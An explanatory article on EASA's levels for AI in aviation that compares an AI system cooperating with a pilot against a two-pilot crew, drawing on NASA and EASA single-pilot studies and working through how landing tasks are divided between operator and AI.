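# Human-AI teams compared with human teams: how tasks, roles and feedback change when an AI system cooperates with an operator

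## What is the difference between an AI that assists and an AI that cooperates?

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and one AI system whose work is interdependent. The idea matters most in safety-critical occupations where two trained people, such as an airliner's captain and first officer, have long shared a job and checked each other. An AI system can join such a pair or replace one of its members, and its work can range from tidying up a display to flying the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, has sorted these possibilities into levels. The *operator*, whom EASA calls the "end user", is the trained person who works with the AI system in real time, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

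As an airliner slows on its approach to a runway, the crew puts it into landing configuration by extending the flaps in stages and lowering the landing gear. One kind of AI system works out when to extend the flaps and displays a suggestion, and the pilot moves the lever. Another kind extends the flaps itself and displays a message that it has done so. If a busy pilot misses the suggestion, the flaps stay where they are. With the second system, the flaps move even if the pilot misses the message, and a wrong setting remains until somebody notices it and uses the *override*, the operator's power to stop, reverse or replace an action of the AI.

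The first arrangement is assistance, or Level 1 on EASA's scale, and the second is cooperation, or Level 2A. EASA gives automatic approach configuration as an example of Level 2A in Issue 02 of its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is the basis for its later rulemaking.

### Levels 0 to 3B

EASA based its scale on a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. They divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between options, and carrying out the choice. The lower levels of EASA's scale follow these functions in order. Once the AI both chooses and acts, the levels differ in how much authority the operator gives up. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval.

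Level 0 was added after Issue 02. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes it as the automated gathering and analysis of information with no direct contact with an operator and no link to a decision. Software that processes sensor data in the background would fit this description.

At Level 1A, "human augmentation", the AI organises, combines or extrapolates information to help the operator perceive or understand more. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article by 120magl for drone pilots, gives the example of an AI-enhanced weather radar. At Level 1B, the AI also helps the operator choose. EASA's example is a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or corrects. FOR-DEC AI, a more ambitious cockpit system, sets out operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares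 for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. The system's maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would place it at Level 1B by EASA's criteria.

Level 2A is cooperation. EASA's examples include the landing configuration and an AI system that flies an automatic landing and, at decision height (the point where the aircraft must either continue or break off the approach), either lands or goes around. The pilot can still go around if the system has selected a landing. Level 2B is collaboration, such as between a pilot and a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The two work towards common goals, exchange information in ordinary language and redivide the work when circumstances change.

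Level 3 is "advanced automation". At Level 3A, a person still safeguards the operation. EASA describes someone who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B, no operator takes part, as with a delivery drone that nobody monitors.

Under EASA's classification, an AI system keeps a single level, set by its highest capability, whereas on older automation scales the same equipment can move up and down between phases of a flight. An assistant that gives advice for nine hours and sets the flaps in the last ten minutes is therefore a Level 2 system throughout. Developers also have to classify the whole task that the operator performs with the system. If they split it into small functions, some will look autonomous only because nobody was meant to monitor them, and the level will be too high.

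Issue 02 applies only to systems that contain machine learning, so an ordinary autopilot has no AI level, although autopilots have acted on pilots' behalf for decades. For EASA, the new element is the combination of automatic action with behaviour learned from training data. Engineers cannot trace such behaviour line by line to a written requirement.

### The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2

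The difference is who carries out the action. At Level 1, the AI supports the operator, who makes every decision and performs every action. At Level 2, the AI can select and carry out actions, while the operator keeps full oversight and can override any action at any time.

A pilot who makes all the decisions may still be working with a Level 2 system, because EASA counts as Level 2A the case where the operator decides on a course of action and the AI then executes it. For example, the pilot may decide to configure the aircraft for landing, and the system then runs through the steps. In the decision-height example, the AI also makes the choice. Both count as cooperation, though they place different demands on the pilot.

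EASA's rule that the operator implements every action at Level 1 is hard to reconcile with a note in Issue 02. According to the note, a Level 1 system may also implement some actions automatically, depending on how the operator uses it, without affecting its classification. One plausible reading is that the note covers conventional equipment that only carries out a confirmed choice, such as a radio that retunes itself after the pilot accepts a suggested frequency, but EASA does not state this. When the level is in doubt, EASA says the applicant should assume the higher one.

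Some pilots object to any move from assistance to cooperation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-making authority. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the EASA proposals, the association cautions against any framework that regulators or companies could read as granting AI systems "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical settings. Under EASA's descriptions, this objection applies to Level 2B, where the operator's authority is partial, but not to Level 2A, where it is full. The decision-height example makes Level 2A harder to defend, because the pilot can reverse the AI's choice only in the few seconds before touchdown, and having so little time to reverse a choice gives the pilot less power than making it. The objection is much weaker for an assistant that configures the aircraft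 on the pilot's command.

### The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3

Level 2 and Level 3 differ in how much authority the operator releases to the AI and whether oversight is continuous. At Level 2, the operator releases at most partial authority, actively monitors the AI's tasks and can intervene in every action. At Level 3, the AI has full authority to make and implement decisions. A Level 3A operator monitors from a distance and, after an alert, intervenes in selected decisions where safety or security requires it.

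The practical test is what the person does when nothing has gone wrong. A pilot beside a virtual co-pilot follows the flight, while the supervisor of a drone fleet may be attending to another drone, or to none, and depends on an alarm to learn that something needs correcting. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's more recent work on Level 3 goes further, and the draft of Issue 03 describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a human.

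### Cooperation and collaboration compared

The split within Level 2 depends partly on *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows that the aircraft is high on the approach, that it will need to lose speed quickly, and so that the next flap setting is due soon. EASA, which does not attribute awareness to machines, calls the machine counterpart "situation representation" and uses "shared situation awareness" for a human-AI team only as shorthand.

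| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal | The operator's own goal, which the AI helps to achieve | A predefined goal that both share |
| Division of tasks | Predefined | Open to change in real time |
| Communication | Feedback on decisions and actions; richer communication not essential | Essential, in both directions |
| Shared situation awareness | Not implied | Required |
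| Operator's authority | Full | Partial |
| EASA's example | Automatic approach configuration | Virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew |

A Level 2A system has to tell the operator what it decides and does, because EASA's definition of cooperation includes informative feedback. But EASA writes that communication is "not a paramount capability" for cooperation, so the system need not be able to hold a conversation, ask what the pilot intends or negotiate over who does what. EASA calls this a "directive approach", in which the operator directs and the system works within a division of tasks that its designers set in advance.

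If air traffic control assigned a different runway late in the approach, a Level 2A assistant would continue with its allotted tasks. The pilot would have to work out whether those tasks still suited the new plan, and redirect or override the system if they did not. A Level 2B system would need to represent the new situation, exchange information with the pilot about it, and perhaps take over speed control while the pilot dealt with the route. When the division of tasks can change in flight, both sides need an up-to-date picture of who is doing what, so EASA ties real-time reallocation to shared situation awareness and communication.

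EASA defines a goal as a predefined purpose that directs the team's effort, and developers must list the goals for each operator before the system enters service. The "shared goal" of Level 2B means that the designers built the operator's and the AI's roles around the same outcome, not that the AI wants anything. In cooperation, they built the AI's role around helping the operator achieve the operator's own goal.

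### Which of the documents are binding

None of the documents that set out these levels is law. EASA first published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*. In December 2021 it published a concept paper with what it called the "first usable guidance" for Level 1, and a second roadmap followed in May 2023. On 6 March 2024 it released Issue 02 of the concept paper, which extended the guidance to Level 2 and split that level into cooperation and collaboration, according to Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

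Issue 02 is provisional guidance. EASA wrote that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. It can still affect an individual manufacturer, because EASA may bring its contents into a certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document the agency uses to handle particular issues. For supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, EASA said it would initially exclude the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft software and hardware, A and B, which apply where an error could contribute to the most serious failures. This limit would therefore have been an obstacle in 2024 for a learned system central to flight control, whether it assisted or cooperated.

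The binding law consists of the existing aviation regulations and the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and whose obligations apply in phases. Article 108 of the Act amends the basic aviation regulation, and EASA must incorporate the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this task, is based on Issue 02. It starts with a generic framework, then moves to the rules for separate domains such as aircrew, air operations and air traffic management.

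The first product is NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA released on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. It covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's summary, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. The proposal is not binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them.

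EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the generic framework to the rules of each domain, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote, and there was no sign of it by early December.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. In early December EASA still presented the text as a proposed issue, so it is draft guidance with less standing than Issue 02.

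The newer texts appear not to change the substance of Level 2. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 still describes it as people and AI cooperating or collaborating, with automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. 120magl's account of the NPA uses "directed" for Level 2A and "supervised" for Level 2B, as Issue 02 does. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 keeps the contrast between helping with the operator's goal and pursuing a shared one, and the operator can still override the AI at any moment. These last two are secondary accounts and could have missed a change of wording.

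In Issue 02, "human-AI teaming" refers to all of Level 2, but according to the blog, Proposed Issue 03 uses the term only for Level 2B. Under this narrower usage, a pilot and an assistant that sets the flaps would be cooperating but would not be a team.

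## What does a second person contribute to a team?

EASA's levels classify an AI system by the actions it can take and the authority the operator gives up. A human colleague carries out assigned tasks but also does work that task lists cover poorly, such as questioning a number that looks wrong or noticing that the other pilot has stopped answering.

### Two pilots on a flight deck

For each flight, one pilot is the *pilot flying* and the other is the *pilot monitoring*. The roles do not depend on rank, and a captain and first officer commonly swap them between flights. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, moves the flaps and landing gear when the pilot flying asks, and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying.

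When a controller clears a flight to descend to 9,000 feet, the pilot monitoring repeats the altitude over the radio, and the controller listens to this *read-back* for mistakes. The pilot flying sets 9,000 in the autopilot's altitude window and says the number aloud. The pilot monitoring then looks at the window and confirms it. This is a *cross-check*, a second team member's verification of a decision or action. The controller and both pilots therefore each have a chance to catch a misheard altitude before the aircraft levels off at it. With 1,000 feet to go, the pilot monitoring makes a *call-out*, a short standard phrase that announces an event or a deviation. If the speed drifts, the call is "speed", and the pilot flying acknowledges it and corrects the speed.

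Because the calls are standard, a missing answer suggests that something may be wrong. Many airlines teach pilots to suspect incapacitation and take control when a colleague fails to respond to two successive calls. Subtler incapacitation takes longer to spot. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 study that simulated it, in which detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of a minute and a half. A colleague can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour, and then ask a question to find out more.

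Pilots also help without being asked. If the runway changes late and the pilot flying is busy with the new route, the pilot monitoring may offer to set up the approach and put off a call from the cabin. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US military, cites research on military teams in training in which the most successful teams communicated clearly and took on additional tasks when needed. The review attributes much of this ability to anticipate teammates' needs to *shared mental models*, a common understanding of the situation and of each other's roles and likely behaviour.

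*Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, an analysis of how one pilot might operate an airliner, found that many of the second pilot's functions are checking, surveillance and monitoring. Automated systems or ground staff would have to take over these functions. A designer who counted only control movements and radio calls would therefore underestimate the second pilot's job.

### Two controllers at one sector

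Air traffic control centres often pair two people as well. The *executive controller* speaks to the aircraft in a block of airspace, called a sector, and keeps them apart. The *planner* works further ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each flight will enter and leave. If two flights are due to arrive at the same level, the planner can telephone the neighbouring sector and ask for one to come in lower, so the executive controller never has to solve the conflict.

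The planner sees the same traffic display as the executive controller and can usually hear the radio, so the planner can catch a wrong read-back. When the executive controller starts to fall behind, the planner can take over telephone calls or ask the supervisor to split the sector between two teams. But the planner also has a separate job and can check the executive controller's work only when that job allows. In a busy period both people have more to do, so the planner has less time to check when a check would be most useful.

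### Crew resource management

A second person can see a problem and still fail to change the outcome. In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 kept the aircraft circling near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

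NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and soon afterwards United began a training programme that became known as *crew resource management*. It teaches pilots to use everyone and everything available to them. Captains learn to invite doubts, and junior pilots learn to state a concern plainly and repeat it if nothing happens. Crews practise briefing each other, dividing the work in an emergency and admitting when they have too much to do. Pilots need to be taught these skills because rank, politeness and stress make them harder to use.

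### The arithmetic of a cross-check

A checker can reduce the number of undetected errors. For example, if an actor makes an error with probability *e* and a checker misses an error with probability *m*, the share of actions with an undetected error is *e* × *m*, provided the two failures are independent. Independence here means that whatever leads the actor to err does not also make the checker more likely to miss the error.

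Even an imperfect checker can remove most errors. Suppose the actor makes an error in 1% of actions (*e* = 0.01) and the checker misses 10% of those errors (*m* = 0.1). In 10,000 actions, the actor makes 100 errors and the checker catches 90, leaving 10.

However, two people with the same training who look at the same display may share a blind spot. Suppose that neither can recognise a fraction *s* of the errors, and that the checker misses the rest at the usual rate *m*. The share of actions with an uncaught error becomes *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]. If *s* is 0.2, that is 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.08), or 28 errors in 10,000 actions instead of 10. A more vigilant checker would help little, because 20 of the 28 errors are in the shared blind spot.

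Inattention has a similar effect when it affects both people at the same time. Suppose the whole crew is tired during one action in ten. In those 1,000 actions, the actor makes 50 errors and the checker misses half of them. In the other 9,000, the actor also makes 50 errors, but the checker misses only one in 18. Averaged over all 10,000 actions, *e* is still 0.01 and *m* is still 0.1. Yet about 28 errors go uncaught, because the checker is most likely to miss an error when the actor is most likely to make one.

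A second pilot may not catch an error when both pilots are hurrying. AOPA's *Turbine Intro From the Editor* cites the December 1995 accident at Cali, Colombia, as a reminder that having two pilots does not guarantee safety. The crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late change of approach and had to hurry. The captain entered the letter R into the flight computer for a nearby radio beacon, but the computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it, and neither pilot verified the new course in time. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 people died.

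The arithmetic is the same regardless of who acts and who checks, so it also applies when an AI system asks the operator for a cross-check, which EASA covers in its objective HF-04.

### Predictability, directability and common ground

Working together involves more than checking. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich (2004) set out what people need from each other in joint activity and asked what it would take for machines to provide it. They began with what they called the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, put the common task ahead of some private ones, and help keep coordination from breaking down. A partner who can no longer keep up is expected to say so.

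From this they derived requirements that all the parties must meet. *Mutual predictability* means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan their own. For example, the pilot flying can begin to slow the aircraft because he or she expects the other pilot to extend the flaps when asked. *Directability* means that one party can redirect the other when conditions or priorities change, as when a captain tells a first officer to leave the checklist and call the cabin. *Common ground* is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. It goes out of date as events move on, so people have to keep testing and repairing it, and much of the talk on a flight deck serves this purpose.

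Most of the ten challenges concern how to achieve these ends. A team player must model the other participants' intentions, make its own status and intentions obvious, interpret others' signals, negotiate goals, direct attention to what matters and limit the effort that coordination takes. Klein and colleagues also noted that these aims can conflict. A machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, which may make the user hesitate to adapt to it.

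A human colleague needs the least preparation to be directable, because one pilot can redirect another in ordinary words, even in a situation nobody foresaw. People also build common ground without special equipment. Two pilots share a language, a profession and a view of the same instruments, and either can ask what the other is doing. Physical presence also helps. When NASA seated the two pilots of a simulated flight apart, they acknowledged each other less and knew less about what the other was doing.

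Predictability depends more on design. Two pilots who have never met can fly together safely because their airline has prescribed the procedures and phrases and trained both to use them. Crew resource management does the same for upward directability, a first officer's ability to change a captain's mind. People bring the general abilities, and airlines have spent decades shaping them into a reliable crew, whereas the designers of an AI system would have to supply both the abilities and the shaping.

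### NASA's experiment with an absent pilot

Researchers at NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measured what the second pilot adds by removing that pilot from the cockpit. Bailey, Kramer and colleagues reported the overall results in 2017, and *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes them in detail. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flights were normal, and others included one of six failures, such as a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings or a runaway rudder trim.

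The crews flew in three configurations. In the first, both pilots were on duty. In the second, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight, and could not return until two minutes after the failure alert. In the third, one pilot flew alone throughout. The crews used a present-day cockpit with no added technology.

Every flight ended in a safe landing. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately and held the flight path better. Across the failure scenarios, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than pilots in the other configurations. When their workload grew too high, they dropped tasks and then made errors. Pilots in every configuration made errors, however, and the analysis of those errors was unfinished at publication.

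Two further papers describe single failures in detail. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues examined a leak that began about five minutes before the descent and could disconnect the autopilot. Full crews took an average of 0.9 minutes to start the correct checklist, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes in the other two configurations. For crews with a resting pilot, most of the difference came from a two-minute wait imposed by the experimenters. Lone pilots were slower because they had to fly by hand while searching the handbook.

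Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other worked through the checklists while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes. He had neither commanded the descent nor re-engaged the autopilot. The descent was within his clearance, so it caused no harm, but a monitoring pilot would have had good reason to point it out.

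One crew with a resting pilot lost common ground over a checklist. When the captain came back, the first officer had the checklist open in his lap but did not say how far he had got. The captain started too far down the list and missed two items, one of which was to switch off overheating hydraulic pumps.

The other paper, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues' *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, covers a broken generator shaft that set off confusing warning lights. Completing the critical checklist disconnects the generator drive, which prevents further damage and possibly a fire. As electrical power ran short, the air-conditioning units also tripped off occasionally, and the cabin lost pressure unless somebody kept resetting them.

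| | Both pilots on duty | One resting, then recalled | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the critical drive-shaft checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure after the drive-shaft failure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Mean safety rating, drive-shaft failure | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Mean safety rating, hydraulic failure | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

*The pilot flying rated safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).*

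Two of the six full crews never ran the critical checklist, and both pilots in those crews seem to have missed the same problem. The warning lights showed which systems had failed but not the underlying cause, so the second pilot saw the same misleading information as the first. With only six runs in each configuration, the difference between four crews and two could easily be due to chance. The pattern across scenarios and the pilots' own ratings are stronger evidence. The pilots rated flying alone on the unacceptable side even in normal flight, although these are the opinions of people whose jobs are at stake.

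Kramer and colleagues concluded that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. Their experiment supports this for the cockpit they tested. It cannot show how much of the second pilot's contribution a redesign would recover, because they did not replace the missing pilot with anything. Some later experimenters gave an AI system a place in the team.

### EASA's research on flying with one pilot

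Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which two pilots would handle take-off, landing and other busy phases, and one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Long-haul flights that now carry three or four pilots could then fly with two. A possible later step is *single-pilot operations*, in which one pilot would fly from start to finish.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas and required that they be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, with 150-minute periods of cruise under one pilot. In June 2025 EASA published the conclusion that, with current cockpit designs, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations.

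One obstacle was detecting incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues wanted a monitoring system to match the average of 90 seconds that a fellow pilot takes to notice it, but found no single instrument that could measure every form of impairment. Cameras and eye trackers may work poorly when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they wouldn't notice a pilot who fell ill just after one visit until the next, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

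Cross-checking was a similar problem. The researchers expected an aircraft system to be able to check some predictable tasks, but not all tasks and decisions, so the lone pilot would have to check their own work. In one experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together, using a routine that runs from facts and options to a final check. One case cannot show how often this would happen, but it illustrates how a second pilot can help catch an error. Almost all the participants were worried about the missing cross-check.

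A resting pilot takes longer to help than a colleague in the next seat. *Sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. The pilot at the controls may also be tired. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot flying, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat for two and a half hours, although healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

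Some results were more favourable to the proposal. Workload in uneventful cruise was comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. Pilots are already sometimes alone at the controls. European guidance lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the seat, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would make such periods much longer and have the resting pilot sleep outside the cockpit.

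The conclusion is limited by the available evidence. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. A future cockpit might pass the same assessment, but those who want to change the crew still bear the burden of proof.

In January 2025, EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Since the study, EASA has focused its rulemaking on "smart cockpit" technology for flights that still have two pilots, including systems that reduce workload and monitor alertness. It could reconsider smaller crews only with data from such flights.

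### The dispute over smaller crews

The manufacturers' case for smaller crews begins with the long decline in crew size. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), traces it from four crew members on the de Havilland Comet in 1952 to three on the Boeing 747-300 in 1983 and two on the Airbus A350 in 2015. Automation replaced the radio operator, navigator and flight engineer, and its advocates see no reason to stop at two. The original motive was cost, and fear of a pilot shortage later became another. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argued in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* that smaller crews could save money without reducing safety if airlines introduced them properly. According to AOPA, Airbus made a similar argument for long-haul cruise, saying that automation would manage most of the chores and that the change would be gradual.

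A weakness of the historical argument is that the last two crew members also check each other, which is different from the specialist work that automation took over. Battiste, Matessa and colleagues (2017) explain in *Enhanced ground support* that crews have long stayed at two because each pilot guards against the other's mistakes and incapacitation. The savings are uncertain too. Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's costs would not change under extended minimum-crew operations, and saw no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. A better argument is that pilots could rest more. Some pilots in Werfelman's account of the NASA study thought that a sleeping period could reduce fatigue, if the sleep was good and the lone pilot was reliably monitored.

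Pilot unions oppose both versions. The US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) set out its objections in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) and has elsewhere pointed to heavier workload, weaker coordination and the loss of a layer of monitoring. It cites the NASA experiment as proof that flying alone is an unacceptable risk in an emergency. The researchers reached a similar conclusion, but ALPA omits that every lone pilot landed safely. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), ALPA questions whether rest on board would keep a lone pilot alert, and how well the resting pilot would perform after waking.

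In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, controllers and engineers. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, it calls the proposals cost-cutting and wants AI to support a two-pilot crew, not replace either pilot. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the unions want to protect jobs and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft. The experimental evidence favours the unions on present cockpits, but it does not show that no future system could do the second pilot's work.

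A recent US decision bears on how far safeguards can compensate for a missing pilot. The FAA had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two, subject to conditions, but it withdrew those exemptions with effect from 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The German news report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the conditions. The accidents are weak evidence about long-haul cruise, because small business jets differ from airliners in their pilots and supervision. The breaches are more relevant, because most pilots in the EASA study also found it hard to follow a rule, in their case that a colleague who has just woken must wait before helping. This was especially hard when the colleague was the captain.

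## How are tasks divided between operator and AI in advance?

Two airline pilots know before they board who will move the flap lever, because their airline's procedures assign that task to one of the two roles. When an AI system moves the flaps, its designers have to decide this long before any flight. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper provides designers with terms for describing how tasks are divided. Human-factors researchers have argued since 1951 about how to choose a good division.

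### Goals, tasks and owners

EASA's description starts with a goal and divides it into *high-level tasks*, which are clusters of tasks at the highest level where the operator and the AI interact. Each cluster consists of *tasks*, which are single, self-contained activities. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the high-level task is to descend. The AI controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. The example describes a Level 2B team, but the same hierarchy applies at Level 2A.

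Each task is assigned to either the operator or the AI, never to both at once. Either can have several tasks at the same time, and a task can move from one to the other between phases. If a pilot and an AI were both responsible for the throttles, they could move them against each other, or the pilot could neglect them in the belief that the AI was controlling them.

Tasks assigned separately to the pilot and the AI can still affect each other. When the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, and the AI has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to hold the speed. Designers therefore have to decide who is responsible for each task and work out how the pilot's actions affect the AI's tasks, and vice versa.

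The *allocation scheme* is the set of tasks that can be assigned to either the operator or the AI. The *allocation pattern* is the set assigned to the AI at a given moment. EASA illustrates both with a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending flaps, setting a reference altitude, engaging the autopilot and setting thrust, but no function unrelated to altitude. The scheme stays the same throughout the flight, while the pattern changes with the flight phase. In the initial climb, the system might control flaps, thrust, attitude and speed. In cruise, it might only monitor and manage speed.

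### The division in notation

Let *T* be the set of tasks that make up a high-level task. The allocation scheme *S* is the subset of *T* that the AI may own. Tasks outside *S* always belong to the operator. For each task *t* and phase of flight *p*, the function *a*(*t*, *p*) gives the task's owner, either the operator or the AI, so each task has exactly one owner in each phase. The allocation pattern in phase *p* is the set of tasks *t* in *S* for which *a*(*t*, *p*) = AI.

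Suppose that *T* contains five tasks: setting the flaps, lowering or raising the landing gear, controlling speed, reading out the checklist and answering it. Suppose also that *S* contains the flaps, the gear and the reading of the checklist. The designers might fix these patterns:

| Phase | The AI's tasks | The pilot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | None | All five |
| Early approach | Flaps | Gear, speed, reading and answering the checklist |
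| Final approach | Flaps, gear, reading the checklist | Speed, answering the checklist |
| Go-around | Flaps, gear | Speed, reading and answering the checklist |

At Level 2A, the designers fix both *S* and every row of this table before the system enters service. At Level 2B, *S* is fixed too, but the pattern can change while the team works.

Fixing the pattern makes the system much easier to test. Each of the three tasks in *S* can go to the pilot or the AI, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns are possible in each phase. The designers of the Level 2A system need to test only the four patterns in the table. If the system could adopt any pattern in any phase, there would be 32 combinations of phase and pattern. With ten tasks in *S*, there would be 1,024 patterns per phase. Designers could exclude many of them as senseless, but they would still have far more to test and pilots far more to learn.

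If the pilot overrides the AI by moving the flap lever by hand during the final approach, the pilot is doing a task that the table assigns to the AI. The designers have to decide in advance what the system does next, such as leaving the flaps alone until landing or resuming control when the pilot hands them back. A pilot who expected one and got the other could land with the wrong flap setting.

### Configuring an airliner for landing

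The next two tables are illustrative. The two-pilot version simplifies common airline practice, and the exact calls vary between airlines. The Level 2A version describes an imaginary system during the final approach phase of the example above.

*Two pilots*

| Task | Decides | Acts | Checks | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Pilot monitoring checks the speed first, then the flap position | Pilot flying calls for the setting; pilot monitoring confirms it |
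| Gear | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Both look for the lights that show the gear is locked | Pilot flying calls for the gear; pilot monitoring confirms it |
| Speed | Pilot flying | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Pilot monitoring calls out deviations |
| Checklist | Pilot flying asks for it | Pilot monitoring reads; pilot flying answers | Both | Pilot monitoring announces that it is complete |

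*One pilot and a Level 2A system*

| Task | Decides | Acts | Checks | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps | AI | AI | AI checks the speed first; pilot checks the flap position | AI, before and after |
| Gear | AI | AI, unless the pilot refuses | Pilot looks for the lights | AI, before and after |
| Speed | Pilot | Pilot | Nobody | Nobody, apart from conventional warnings |
| Checklist | AI starts it | AI reads; pilot answers | Pilot | AI announces that it is complete |

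The largest loss is in the speed row. The pilot monitoring used to watch the speed and call out deviations, and the new division assigns that work to nobody. EASA's objective that an AI system should detect poor decisions by the operator in time-critical situations is one of a group written for Level 2B. A Level 2A system could therefore meet the definition of cooperation without checking the pilot. The designers could add a speed call-out, but only if they noticed that the second pilot had been providing one.

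The checklist works by having one person read and another look and answer, so the designers have to split it into two tasks to follow the one-owner rule. If they gave both tasks to the AI, it would be checking its own work, and a faulty flap sensor could cause both a wrong setting and a false confirmation. For the same reason, the pilot needs an indication of flap position that does not depend on that sensor.

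The AI controls the flaps and the pilot controls the speed, but the two tasks depend on each other. Extending the flaps above their maximum speed can damage them, so if the pilot slows down late, the AI has to wait, and the pilot needs to know that it is waiting and has not failed. Lowering the landing gear also affects the pilot's task because it adds drag. EASA uses this as an example of an action that the system should announce beforehand, whether or not the pilot has to acknowledge the message.

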